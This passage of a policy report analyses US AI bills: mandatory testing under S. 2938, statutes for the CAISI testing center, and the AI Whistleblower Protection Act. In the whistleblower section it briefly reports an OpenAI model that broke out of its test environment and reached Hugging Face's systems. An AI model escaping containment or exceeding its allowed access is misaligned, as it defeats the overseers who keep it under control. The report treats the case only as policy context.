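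The bill does not define "substantially". Almost no fine-tuning would count if the change were measured by computing power. Some should count if it is measured by effect, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals to help with weapons. Measuring by effect fits the bill's purpose better, but a startup would then have to work out how much it had changed a model before knowing whether the model had to be tested.

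It is also unclear whether operations by different companies are added together. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another continues with 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The bill most naturally reads as covering the final model, even though neither company exceeded the threshold by itself.

S. 2938 partly closes the gap that the Romney bill left for models that never leave the company. Its ban on deployment would not apply to them, because "deploy" again means providing access outside the developer's custody. But the duty to participate falls on every covered developer, including anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", and a developer that breaches it faces the daily fine even if it releases nothing. The Secretary could therefore ask for the weights of a model that only the company's own engineers use.

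MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a generally enthusiastic post giving its author's own views, criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before internal use. This seems too harsh as a reading of the text, but it may be right about what would happen in practice. Developers have to provide materials only "on request", and nothing explicitly requires them to announce a new training run, so the Secretary might not know to ask.

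The company could also argue that the Act applies only to a model "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and that a purely internal tool is not. A system is also covered only if it "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which is not yet true of a run that has just started. The sponsors probably did not see internal use as the main case, since Hawley's press release describes a duty to submit information before deployment. If they did want to cover it, a short clause requiring notice of every large training run would be much more effective than the present definition.

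### Who supported it

Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill as soon as it appeared. Brad Carson, quoted by MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, argued that Congress needs to get serious about oversight if Silicon Valley's innovators are right about what they are building. The argument is clever because companies would struggle to claim to senators that there is nothing to test after telling investors that their systems will surpass human intelligence.

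MIRI's post praises the bill for other reasons. Under the bill, the government would learn what the most advanced models can do, and Congress would have to consider a permanent framework within a year. The bill also takes loss of control seriously. The post approves of one of the bill's most provocative provisions, an instruction to develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The post argues that the plan should also cover international agreements, since testing American models does not stop anyone from building superintelligence abroad.

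More safety groups backed the testing program in 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put a program with the same name into a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Blackburn's version also uses the 10^26 threshold, according to Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). Her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) lists the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Encode and ARI among the supporters.

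That is weaker evidence of support for S. 2938, because the draft runs to nearly 300 pages and also covers children's safety and copyright. The Motion Picture Association is on the same list, presumably for reasons other than the jailbreak tests. However, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network singled out the Energy Department's testing, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI mentioned model evaluation. The quoted statements from Encode and ARI are more general.

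### Objections

The most serious practical objection is that the weights could be stolen from the government, since every extra copy gives thieves another target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) makes this argument against Blackburn's draft, which has the same requirement to hand over materials. It counts 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

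S. 2938 sets no security standard for materials the department holds, which is a bad omission. But if weights were removed from the list altogether, testers could be limited to chatting with a model and may miss abilities that appear once somebody fine-tunes it. One compromise would be for officials to examine the weights on the developer's own computers. The security objection is also weak for an open-weight model, since its developer is about to give the weights to everyone.

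Patrick Coyle, who follows security legislation, notes in *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing the information it receives, either by choice or under the Freedom of Information Act. That act already exempts trade secrets, which reduces the risk from public records requests, but an explicit limit on sharing would still be sensible.

Opinions differ on whether the Energy Department should run the testing. In its favor, it has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience with classified research, as Biometric Update notes. The Foundation for American Innovation would rather leave testing to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which already works with the developers, and objects to building a duplicate in 90 days. That is a good argument about where to put the testers, but it doesn't address whether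 testing should be compulsory. On that question, the foundation argues that voluntary cooperation works and Congress should reinforce it.

S. 2938 provides no new funding, whereas the Romney bill authorized $50 million for its office. The department would have to find expert attackers, run classified tests and write an annual plan using its existing budget, although the plan could ask Congress for more. Because the bill sets no deadlines for tests, an underfunded program might pass models with little scrutiny or keep developers waiting.

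Coyle also called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to turn into active regulation. "Certain" is too strong, since licensing would need another act of Congress. But the bill does order the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements, and MIRI welcomed the bill in its post as a precedent for imposing costs on AI development. Some of its supporters thus see it much as these critics do, as a first step toward stricter rules. Whether that is a reason to oppose the bill depends mostly on what one expects the tests to find.

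S. 2938 also doesn't require anyone to report adverse AI incidents, though it defines them at length. ARI recommended incident reporting in 2026 as a supplement to checks before release, and Daniel Ho of Stanford has called for it too, according to Biometric Update.

### In the Commerce Committee

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day it was introduced. Blackburn joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her influence as chair of a Commerce subcommittee might be enough to get the bill considered, but warned that industry opposition could still stop it. In June, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still showed the referral as the latest action. Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members who had cosponsored the bill.

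By then the administration was reviewing some models before release under the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409. Hawley said he was glad of the informal testing but wanted to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Some Democrats were more critical. In a release from his office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Senator Mark Warner and four colleagues complained that the government's standards for judging a model's risk were opaque and its oversight unpredictable. A statutory program with published duties could help, though S. 2938 would let the department set the testing standards.

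In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites and employees of AI companies had warned of existential risk, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they argued in the letter, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) first reported. But House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day, and President Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

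The prospects for Hawley's bill were not much better in the Senate. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Roll Call that the committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup, but wondered whether the parties could agree. He was working on a different bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on Hawley's bill or on two rival Senate proposals in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Attention in the House was going to another bill, the FRONTIER Act.

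Blumenthal again urged support for S. 2938 at a hearing on September 30, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A Homeland Security subcommittee that Hawley chairs held the hearing, but it could not advance the bill, which was before the Commerce Committee. Hawley used the hearing mainly to promote a new bill on who should pay when AI agents hack into other people's systems.

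## Voluntary testing and a permanent AI safety institute

A voluntary testing body writes standards for AI systems and tests the models that developers agree to share. It can't require a developer to share a model, fine a company that refuses, or delay a release. The United States has had one since early 2024, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specializes in measurement. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before and after release.

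Safety groups wanted Congress, which had not created the AI safety institute, to make it permanent by law. Bills to do this got further than any licensing or mandatory testing bill.

### What a statute would add

The institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Any later president can cancel an executive order, while a statute lasts until Congress repeals it or it expires. In July 2024, the Republican Party adopted a platform promising to repeal Biden's order, which left the institute's future in doubt, as MeriTalk reported.

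Supporters also hoped a statute would make funding steadier, but an authorization only permits spending, and Congress decides separately each year how much to appropriate. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million without an authorizing statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization would mainly give the center's supporters a figure to cite in budget debates. Safety groups also lobbied directly for funding. In April 2024, the Center for AI Safety and four other organizations led a letter, signed by more than 80 organizations, companies and universities, asking Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024).

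Finally, a statute would give the institute a fixed mission. Without one, the Commerce Secretary can rename the institute and change its priorities with a press release.

### The Senate and House bills

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) in April 2024 and rewrote it before the committee vote. The rewritten text, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), would give NIST 90 days to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The institute would assess systems using public information or information that companies volunteered. It would also support red-teaming, develop ways to detect AI-generated content, and work with similar institutes abroad.

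Under the bill, NIST and the Energy Department would jointly run a testbed program for seven years, using classified facilities if necessary. They would look first for security vulnerabilities, including those related to offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Developers of foundation models (general models that others adapt to many tasks) could volunteer their models for testing. The bill would give NIST's director no new enforcement power.

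The House bill came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, with the top Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee. As introduced, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) would create a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST. It would authorize $10 million for one year, and the center would expire after six years. Companies would not have to share data with the center.

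The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the two bills line by line. It prefers the House bill's broader mission but the Senate bill's staffing provisions, which would allow 30 expert hires until 2035, compared with 15 until 2029 in the House bill. The group worried that relying on voluntary cooperation would limit both proposed bodies. It also wanted them to test models directly, and found the language on this in both bills rather indirect.

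Like S. 2938, neither bill would stop a company from releasing a model that the testers had just found dangerous.

The Senate text would also make it hard for the institute to warn others about a model. Only the company and the institute could see material that the company provided and marked confidential. The institute could share "aggregated, deidentified information" with other agencies, but a warning is of little use if it doesn't identify the model. The Future of Life Institute asked for an exception so that the Defense and Homeland Security departments could learn of national security risks. The testers might argue that their own findings are not material the company provided, but the bill does not settle this.

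The House bill has no such secrecy clause, so the center could warn the Pentagon. But no federal, state, local or tribal agency could use the information a company had shared "to regulate the activity" of that company. A developer expecting a state investigation could give its test records to NIST and then argue that the bill, read literally, bars the state from using them. A court would probably let the state use the same records if the state got them from another source, but the bill has no explicit exception for them.

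These clauses have a decent rationale, since a company is unlikely to volunteer damaging information if regulators can then use it. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless called the House bill's ban "highly risky", because it would apply even when the information revealed an urgent danger.

If a company refused to cooperate, the Senate bill's institute could still study the company's released products but not its unreleased models.

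### Testbeds, studies and a bill with real duties

The TEST AI Act (S. 3162), which Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced in 2023, was narrower. It concerned testbeds (facilities where NIST and the Energy Department could try out AI systems) and placed no duties on developers.

Other bills would only have required studies. In July 2023, Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act. It would have had the Department of Health and Human Services assess whether AI, including open-source models, could help someone develop new pathogens or biological or chemical weapons. This was a sensible request in 2023, when senators were debating licenses with little evidence about that risk. But a study doesn't restrict developers, and its value depends on someone acting on the findings. The bill did not become law.

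The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312), from Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, was the only one of these bills to impose real duties on companies, at least as introduced. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress. Before deploying a "high-impact" system, companies would have to send the Commerce Department a transparency report. For a "critical-impact" system, they would have to assess the risks at least 30 days before making it public, reassess them at least every two years, and certify that the system met federal testing standards.

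The companies would do the certifying themselves. The maximum penalty was the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, and a company could avoid it by fixing the problem within 15 days of notice. The Future of Life Institute calculated that $300,000 was 0.00014% of Microsoft's annual revenue. The Secretary could ban a deployment only if the company had intentionally broken the law, no matter how alarming its risk assessment was.

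The bill also defined critical impact by use, covering systems that collect biometric data without consent, run critical infrastructure, or are used in criminal justice. If an electricity company used a frontier model to manage the grid, the duties would fall on the company, not the model's developer. A chatbot would not count as critical-impact merely because it could help with bioweapons. The Future of Life Institute wanted the category to include every general-purpose system more capable than GPT-4.

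The duties and penalties above are from the bill as Thune and Klobuchar introduced it. The committee approved a replacement in July 2024, so the official print from the U.S. Congress shows the original text struck out.

### The markup of July 31, 2024

In May 2024, the Senate's bipartisan AI working group published a roadmap for AI policy. The group's members were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Young. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defense but left the legislation to committees. Three of the four senators sponsored or cosponsored the Cantwell-Young bill, so it was about as close to a leadership-approved safety bill as the Senate had.

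The Commerce Committee pulled the bill from a markup that same month, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, filed dozens of amendments before the next attempt, including one that would have replaced the whole bill. Debating them all could have taken hours.

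On July 29, more than 45 organizations, companies and universities sent the committees a letter of support organized by ARI and ITI. Gastfriend (2024) announced the letter in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*. Amazon was among the signers. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer.

Two days later, the committee approved the bill by voice vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) also records voice votes for S. 3312 and the VET AI Act, a bill on evaluating AI systems. The TEST AI Act passed in a block with more than twenty other measures, including bills on hotel fees and sea turtles. The CREATE AI Act, on computing power for researchers, was the only AI bill to get a recorded vote, and it passed 19 to 7. Voice votes aren't recorded by name, so the record doesn't show how many senators opposed the institute.

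Cruz called the institute "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials", and complained that Biden's order had put NIST in charge of standards that others would use to regulate AI. He also objected to NIST's guidance on generative AI, which listed misinformation, environmental effects and social bias among the risks.

This exaggerates what the bill would do, since the institute would sit inside NIST and could not enforce anything. Cruz had a better point about standards, because voluntary ones don't always stay voluntary. An agency can write them into a contract, and a court can treat them as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Someone who thinks NIST's view of AI risk is politically slanted therefore has reason to worry, even if the institute can't enforce its standards.

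Cruz failed to replace the bill but won some amendments. One required the President to issue a directive barring federal agencies from promoting certain ideas, such as that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". Another restricted the work of temporary fellows and required yearly audits of them. Budd won an amendment barring China from the bill's international coalitions until it met its World Trade Organization commitments. The Future of Life Institute disliked all three. It thought the limits on fellows might keep outside experts away, and that some technical discussion with China would make everyone safer. Young added a foundation that could accept private donations to support NIST. The Future of Life Institute broadly welcomed this but wanted safeguards against donors' influence.

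The Center for AI Policy's *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) praised the committee's work. The House Science Committee approved its own institute bill by voice vote on September 11. The House committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists ARI and the Center for AI Policy as endorsers, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* called the House bills "genuinely useful" but only a beginning.

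### The push at the end of 2024

ARI and ITI tried again in October with their letter to congressional leaders. They argued that a statute would bring certainty and resources, and that without an active institute, other countries might write the rules for AI, but little floor time remained. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), Mintz had judged in August that the committee's bills were unlikely to pass during that Congress, and guessed that Schumer hoped to attach them to must-pass year-end legislation.

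On December 17, the House's bipartisan AI task force, led by Obernolte and Lieu, published its report. It favored handling AI step by step and through existing agencies, which suited a small institute at NIST. But the House had almost no time left to act on the advice.

Cantwell formally reported the Senate bill the next day, 140 days after the markup and 16 days before the Congress ended. FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* lists the bill's last action as its placement on the Senate calendar as item 725. The same day, the House committee received the cost estimate it had requested in September, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). The House bill did not advance past the committee vote, according to The Lobby's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*.

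The reasons both bills stalled are partly guesswork. Schumer, the majority leader, had cosponsored one of them, so his hostility was not a cause. The differences between the two texts also seem too small to explain it. Negotiators could have quickly compromised on staffing and expiry dates, although Democrats might have fought harder over Cruz's directive on equity.

Cruz's opposition probably mattered more. He could have blocked unanimous consent by himself, and after the November election he had good reason to wait. Republicans were about to take control of the Senate, he was in line to chair the Commerce Committee, and the incoming president had promised to repeal the executive order behind the institute.

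### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The institute survived, so the most alarming argument for a statute, that revoking the order would end the institute, was wrong.

The argument about the institute's mission proved more accurate. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation. The center would keep making voluntary agreements and testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies. Safety groups could accept much of this, but Congress did not vote on any of it.

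Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill as S. 3952 in February 2026. The new version would authorize CAISI, and Young's office presents the bill mainly as a way to win the global race in AI (*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). Lieu and Obernolte put a CAISI section into a broader House bill, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516). Its text, as posted on Bill Sponsor, describes the center's purpose in the same words as the 2024 House bill, except for the center's new name.

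The House Science Committee then approved a separate Obernolte bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), by 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. It would rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep its evaluations voluntary. Members added work on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and an assessment of trends in AI that does AI research by itself. The assessment, which covers a central concern of safety groups, was added by voice vote.

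The members could not agree on how much money to authorize. The bill would provide $20 million a year for six years, which Obernolte himself called "insufficient". He proposed an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He told his colleagues and Roll Call that nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

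PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act* still listed the bill as in committee in late August. Two larger drafts also include the idea. Senator Blackburn's draft borrows whole sections of the Cantwell-Young bill, and the Great American AI Act, from Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine a CAISI statute with a three-year override of state AI laws, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). As of December 6, 2026, CAISI had no statute of its own.

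### Were voluntary bills the easiest to pass?

Committees approved institute bills in July 2024, September 2024 and June 2026, with no recorded vote against any of them, while neither the Romney bill nor S. 2938 got a markup. Few other AI proposals have had OpenAI, Google and the Center for AI Policy on the same side.

But few people have a reason to fight for a bill that requires little of anyone. The institute already existed, had some money and was testing models by agreement, so a company that had endorsed the bill would lose very little if it failed. Safety groups had more at stake, but many wanted something stronger. When Lieu and Obernolte introduced their 2026 bill, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed its ideas and said the next step had to be mandatory testing.

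The word "safety" and the link to Biden may have been part of the reason the bill failed in 2024. Both were gone by 2026, and the House committee's vote was unanimous, but the bill still did not become law, so they can't be the whole explanation.

It is also doubtful that avoiding duties on companies helped much on the floor. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which was in the same block as the TEST AI Act on July 31, 2024, requires websites to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of a valid request. It also died with the 118th Congress, but its sponsors reintroduced it, and it became law in May 2025. Victims could tell their stories to Congress in support of it, and its lead sponsor was Ted Cruz.

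## Whistleblower protection for AI workers

A voluntary testing center can examine only the models and records companies choose to share. Employees see far more, but their company can often fire them for reporting it, because most American workers are employed "at will" and an employer may dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower statutes forbid employers from firing workers for making certain reports.

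Congress has mostly written whistleblower laws one sector at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. AI has no federal whistleblower law of its own. The laws that cover private companies mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, but a dangerous AI practice may not break any law.

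*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. New York's is broader, and California's SB 53 protects AI safety warnings if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

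### The events of 2024

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize it. He refused, although doing so put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect people who reported risks that broke no law. They asked companies to promise not to punish people who went public after internal channels had failed.

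The next month, news broke that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that the company made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower awards and get its consent before giving information to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The complaint had a firmer legal basis than the open letter, because SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations. But those rules are little help to an employee who wants to report a dangerous model rather than a securities violation.

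Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Sam Altman that year about the agreements, according to Grassley's office. In 2025, he introduced a bill on the issue.

### What the bill would protect

Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025, with Senator Coons and four other senators from both parties. Representatives Obernolte and Lieu introduced a House companion bill of the same name, H.R. 3460, the same day.

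The bill protects reports about two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let a person acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". An unsecured server holding a frontier model's weights would qualify. A model escaping on its own probably would not, because no person has acquired it. An employee reporting an escape would therefore usually have to rely on the other category.

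That category, an "AI violation", covers any breach of federal law related to AI or committed while developing, deploying or using it. It also covers any failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This second part fills the gap the open letter described, because it includes dangers that aren't illegal.

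S. 1792, however, protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself, as the law for government employees does. The bill's wording may therefore not cover an engineer who tells a manager about a danger within hours of discovering it, because the company has not yet had time to respond. A court would probably try to protect that engineer, since otherwise employees would have a reason to delay reporting. Still, it would be better for the bill to protect reports of the danger itself.

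The part about federal law is very broad. Read literally, the bill would cover a report that an AI company illegally withheld overtime pay from the people labeling its training data, because the company would have broken federal law during the development of AI.

The bill has no compute threshold either. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays a covered individual for work, and its definition of AI includes most machine learning. A hospital that uses AI software to read X-rays would be covered, as would OpenAI. The main exception is for common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. An employer's only duty is not to retaliate, so the bill can reasonably cover far more employers than a licensing bill could.

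### Complaints, remedies and contracts

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the procedures of the airline whistleblower law. The burden of proof is fairly generous to the employee, who has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The employer then has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

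This matters because the parties usually disagree about the reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under the bill, the company would have to produce strong evidence once she had shown that her objections played some part in the firing.

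If the Labor Department reached no final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and get a jury trial. The employee would have to sue within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the important facts, whichever ended first. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) says employees have "up to 10 years to bring a claim", which is misleading because ten years is an outer limit and nobody can sue without first complaining to the department. Under the airline procedures, employees have only 90 days to file that complaint.

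An engineer fired on January 1 would therefore have until April 1 to file a complaint. If she filed on the last day and the department had not decided by September 28, she could go to court. If she waited until May to see a lawyer, she would probably have lost her claim under the bill, despite the six years.

An employee who won would get the job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed, with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Somebody who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would get $900,000 in double back pay. But courts normally subtract what a person earned elsewhere in the meantime, so a sought-after AI researcher who found an equally well-paid job within a week would get little back pay, even doubled. The researcher's unvested shares could be worth much more. The bill doesn't mention equity, but the department or a court could still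 award it as compensation or as another "appropriate remedy".

No contract or company policy could waive these rights, so a company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to punish an employee for reporting to the Attorney General. An employer also couldn't force an employee into arbitration, a private alternative to court, before the employee sought relief under the bill.

The bill would not clearly have helped Kokotajlo. It prohibits retaliation for providing information to listed recipients, but he risked his equity by refusing to sign a document. The bill also creates no right to criticize a company in public, so a non-disparagement agreement would remain valid against such criticism. Under the bill, someone in his position could sign and still talk to Congress, which is valuable but less than he and the other signers wanted.

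### A skipped test, a letter to a senator, a leak and a mistake

Suppose a company's own policy calls for a bioweapons test before each release, and an engineer tells her manager that the team skipped it. Her manager is a protected recipient, as is anyone else at the company she reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. But no federal law required the test, so she would be protected only if she reasonably believed that skipping it was a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. If an earlier version of the model had given useful advice on growing a pathogen, she would have a strong case. If the test was routine and nobody had a particular reason to worry, the company might be free to fire her for complaining.

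Princeton CITP recommends also protecting reports that an employer has broken its own safety and security protocols. That would protect an engineer who reports that her company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less. Mandatory testing would help her too, since skipping a required test would violate federal law.

S. 1792 protects current and former independent contractors, and they can report to any member of Congress, whether or not that member sits on a relevant committee. Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version of the proposal with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them.

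The harder case is a tester who works for an outside evaluation firm hired by an AI developer. The firm pays her, so it is her employer under the bill. If the developer cancels the firm's contract in response to her letter, she may have no claim against the developer. A warning to a manager at the developer might not count as an internal report either. This is a serious gap if independent testing becomes a normal part of AI oversight.

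The bill protects only a "lawful act", so protection also depends on what the letter contains. Describing a danger to a senator is usually lawful, but attaching classified documents is illegal, and attaching trade secrets may be too.

S. 1792 would protect disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, but not to journalists. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 has a very similar list of recipients, and in 2011 a federal appeals court held that the act did not protect two Boeing auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper. S. 1792 would not have protected employees for signing the "Right to Warn" letter either, since the letter was addressed to the public. If an employee told both a regulator and a reporter, the company could say it fired her only for talking to the reporter, but it would have to prove that.

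The bill would protect workers whose reports are mistaken but reasonable, since it covers conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a vulnerability or violation. For example, it would protect a security engineer who reports that outsiders can download a model's weights, even if the exposed files turn out to be decoys.

Judging what is reasonable will be much harder for risks on which experts disagree. Courts applying the "substantial and specific" standard to government employees have considered how likely the harm is, when it might happen and how bad it would be. A researcher who reports that a model gave working instructions for a toxin in 3 of 50 trials should have a strong case on all three. One who believes that the company's research will probably lead to human extinction in ten years would have a strong case on severity but a weak one on timing, and might also struggle to give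 specifics. This bill would give the least reliable protection to people who report risks of this second kind, which some safety groups care about most.

### Paying informants

S. 1792 is meant to leave whistleblowers no worse off than if they had stayed silent, but it doesn't pay them for coming forward. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (S. 1473), from Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Mark Warner, both protects and pays people who report export control violations, such as smuggling AI chips to China.

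Under that bill, an informant whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, would run a secure website for tips and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible tip. Employers could not retaliate against informants. Fines would fund the program, which Rounds's office compares to the SEC's whistleblower program. Federal employees could not collect awards for information they found as part of their jobs.

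The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill from Tom Kean and Julie Johnson in April, but the full House had not passed it by the end of May.

Rewards could attract informants who would not come forward for protection alone. A warehouse manager who expects to lose a career in the industry may want more than the old job back, and $5 million could be enough. Awards can also attract weak or opportunistic tips, though this bill pays only after the government has collected a fine.

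This design would not work well for most AI safety warnings. Smuggling is illegal, so there is a fine to share with the whistleblower, but a danger that breaks no law produces no fine, however valuable the warning. Congress could fund awards from taxes instead, though an official would then have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not happen.

### Support and objections

Twenty-two groups sent a letter backing S. 1792 to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Fisher Phillips dates the letter to June 10, 2025. ARI, Encode and the Secure AI Project signed, but most of the signers were not safety groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, the National Consumers League, the National Employment Law Project and the Young People's Alliance. The signers argued that insiders have often been the first to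 reveal technological dangers, frequently when the conduct was not yet illegal.

Obernolte made a different argument, telling MeriTalk that protecting people who report AI security flaws is "a matter of national security". That argument fits the part of the bill about stolen models well, and probably appeals to Republicans who would be wary of a new employment law.

There were few public objections to the bill, but companies could reasonably raise some, most obviously about trade secrets. According to his office, Chuck Grassley said the bill was not about "upending any non-disclosure agreements or ending companies' rights to confidentiality". This is mostly right, since the bill wouldn't give employees permission to share secrets with competitors or the press. But it doesn't require the people who receive a report to keep it confidential, and a member of Congress can read a company's secrets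 aloud on the floor without being sued.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who confidentially pass trade secrets to officials, but only for reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. The immunity may not cover an employee who sends documents about a danger that breaks no law, and S. 1792 would not clearly help because it protects only a "lawful act". Extending the immunity to the dangers covered by S. 1792, on condition that officials keep the material confidential, would be fairer to both employees and companies.

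The terms are also vague, and no company can know in advance what it means to respond "appropriately" to a danger. Under S. 1792, a company that misjudged the danger completely would owe nothing as long as it did not retaliate against the person who complained, so the vagueness matters less than it would if the bill fined companies for responding badly. The more serious problem is that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a report first, and the employer would then need good records to defend the dismissal.

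S. 1792 would partly overlap with Sarbanes-Oxley, which already protects employees of listed companies who report AI-related securities fraud. The bill stands alone and repeals nothing, although Hansen described it as merging existing laws. Some employees would therefore have two claims with different deadlines and remedies. Such overlap is untidy but common in employment law, and it doesn't affect the main reason for the bill, which is to cover dangers that existing statutes leave out.

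### Why it did not get a markup

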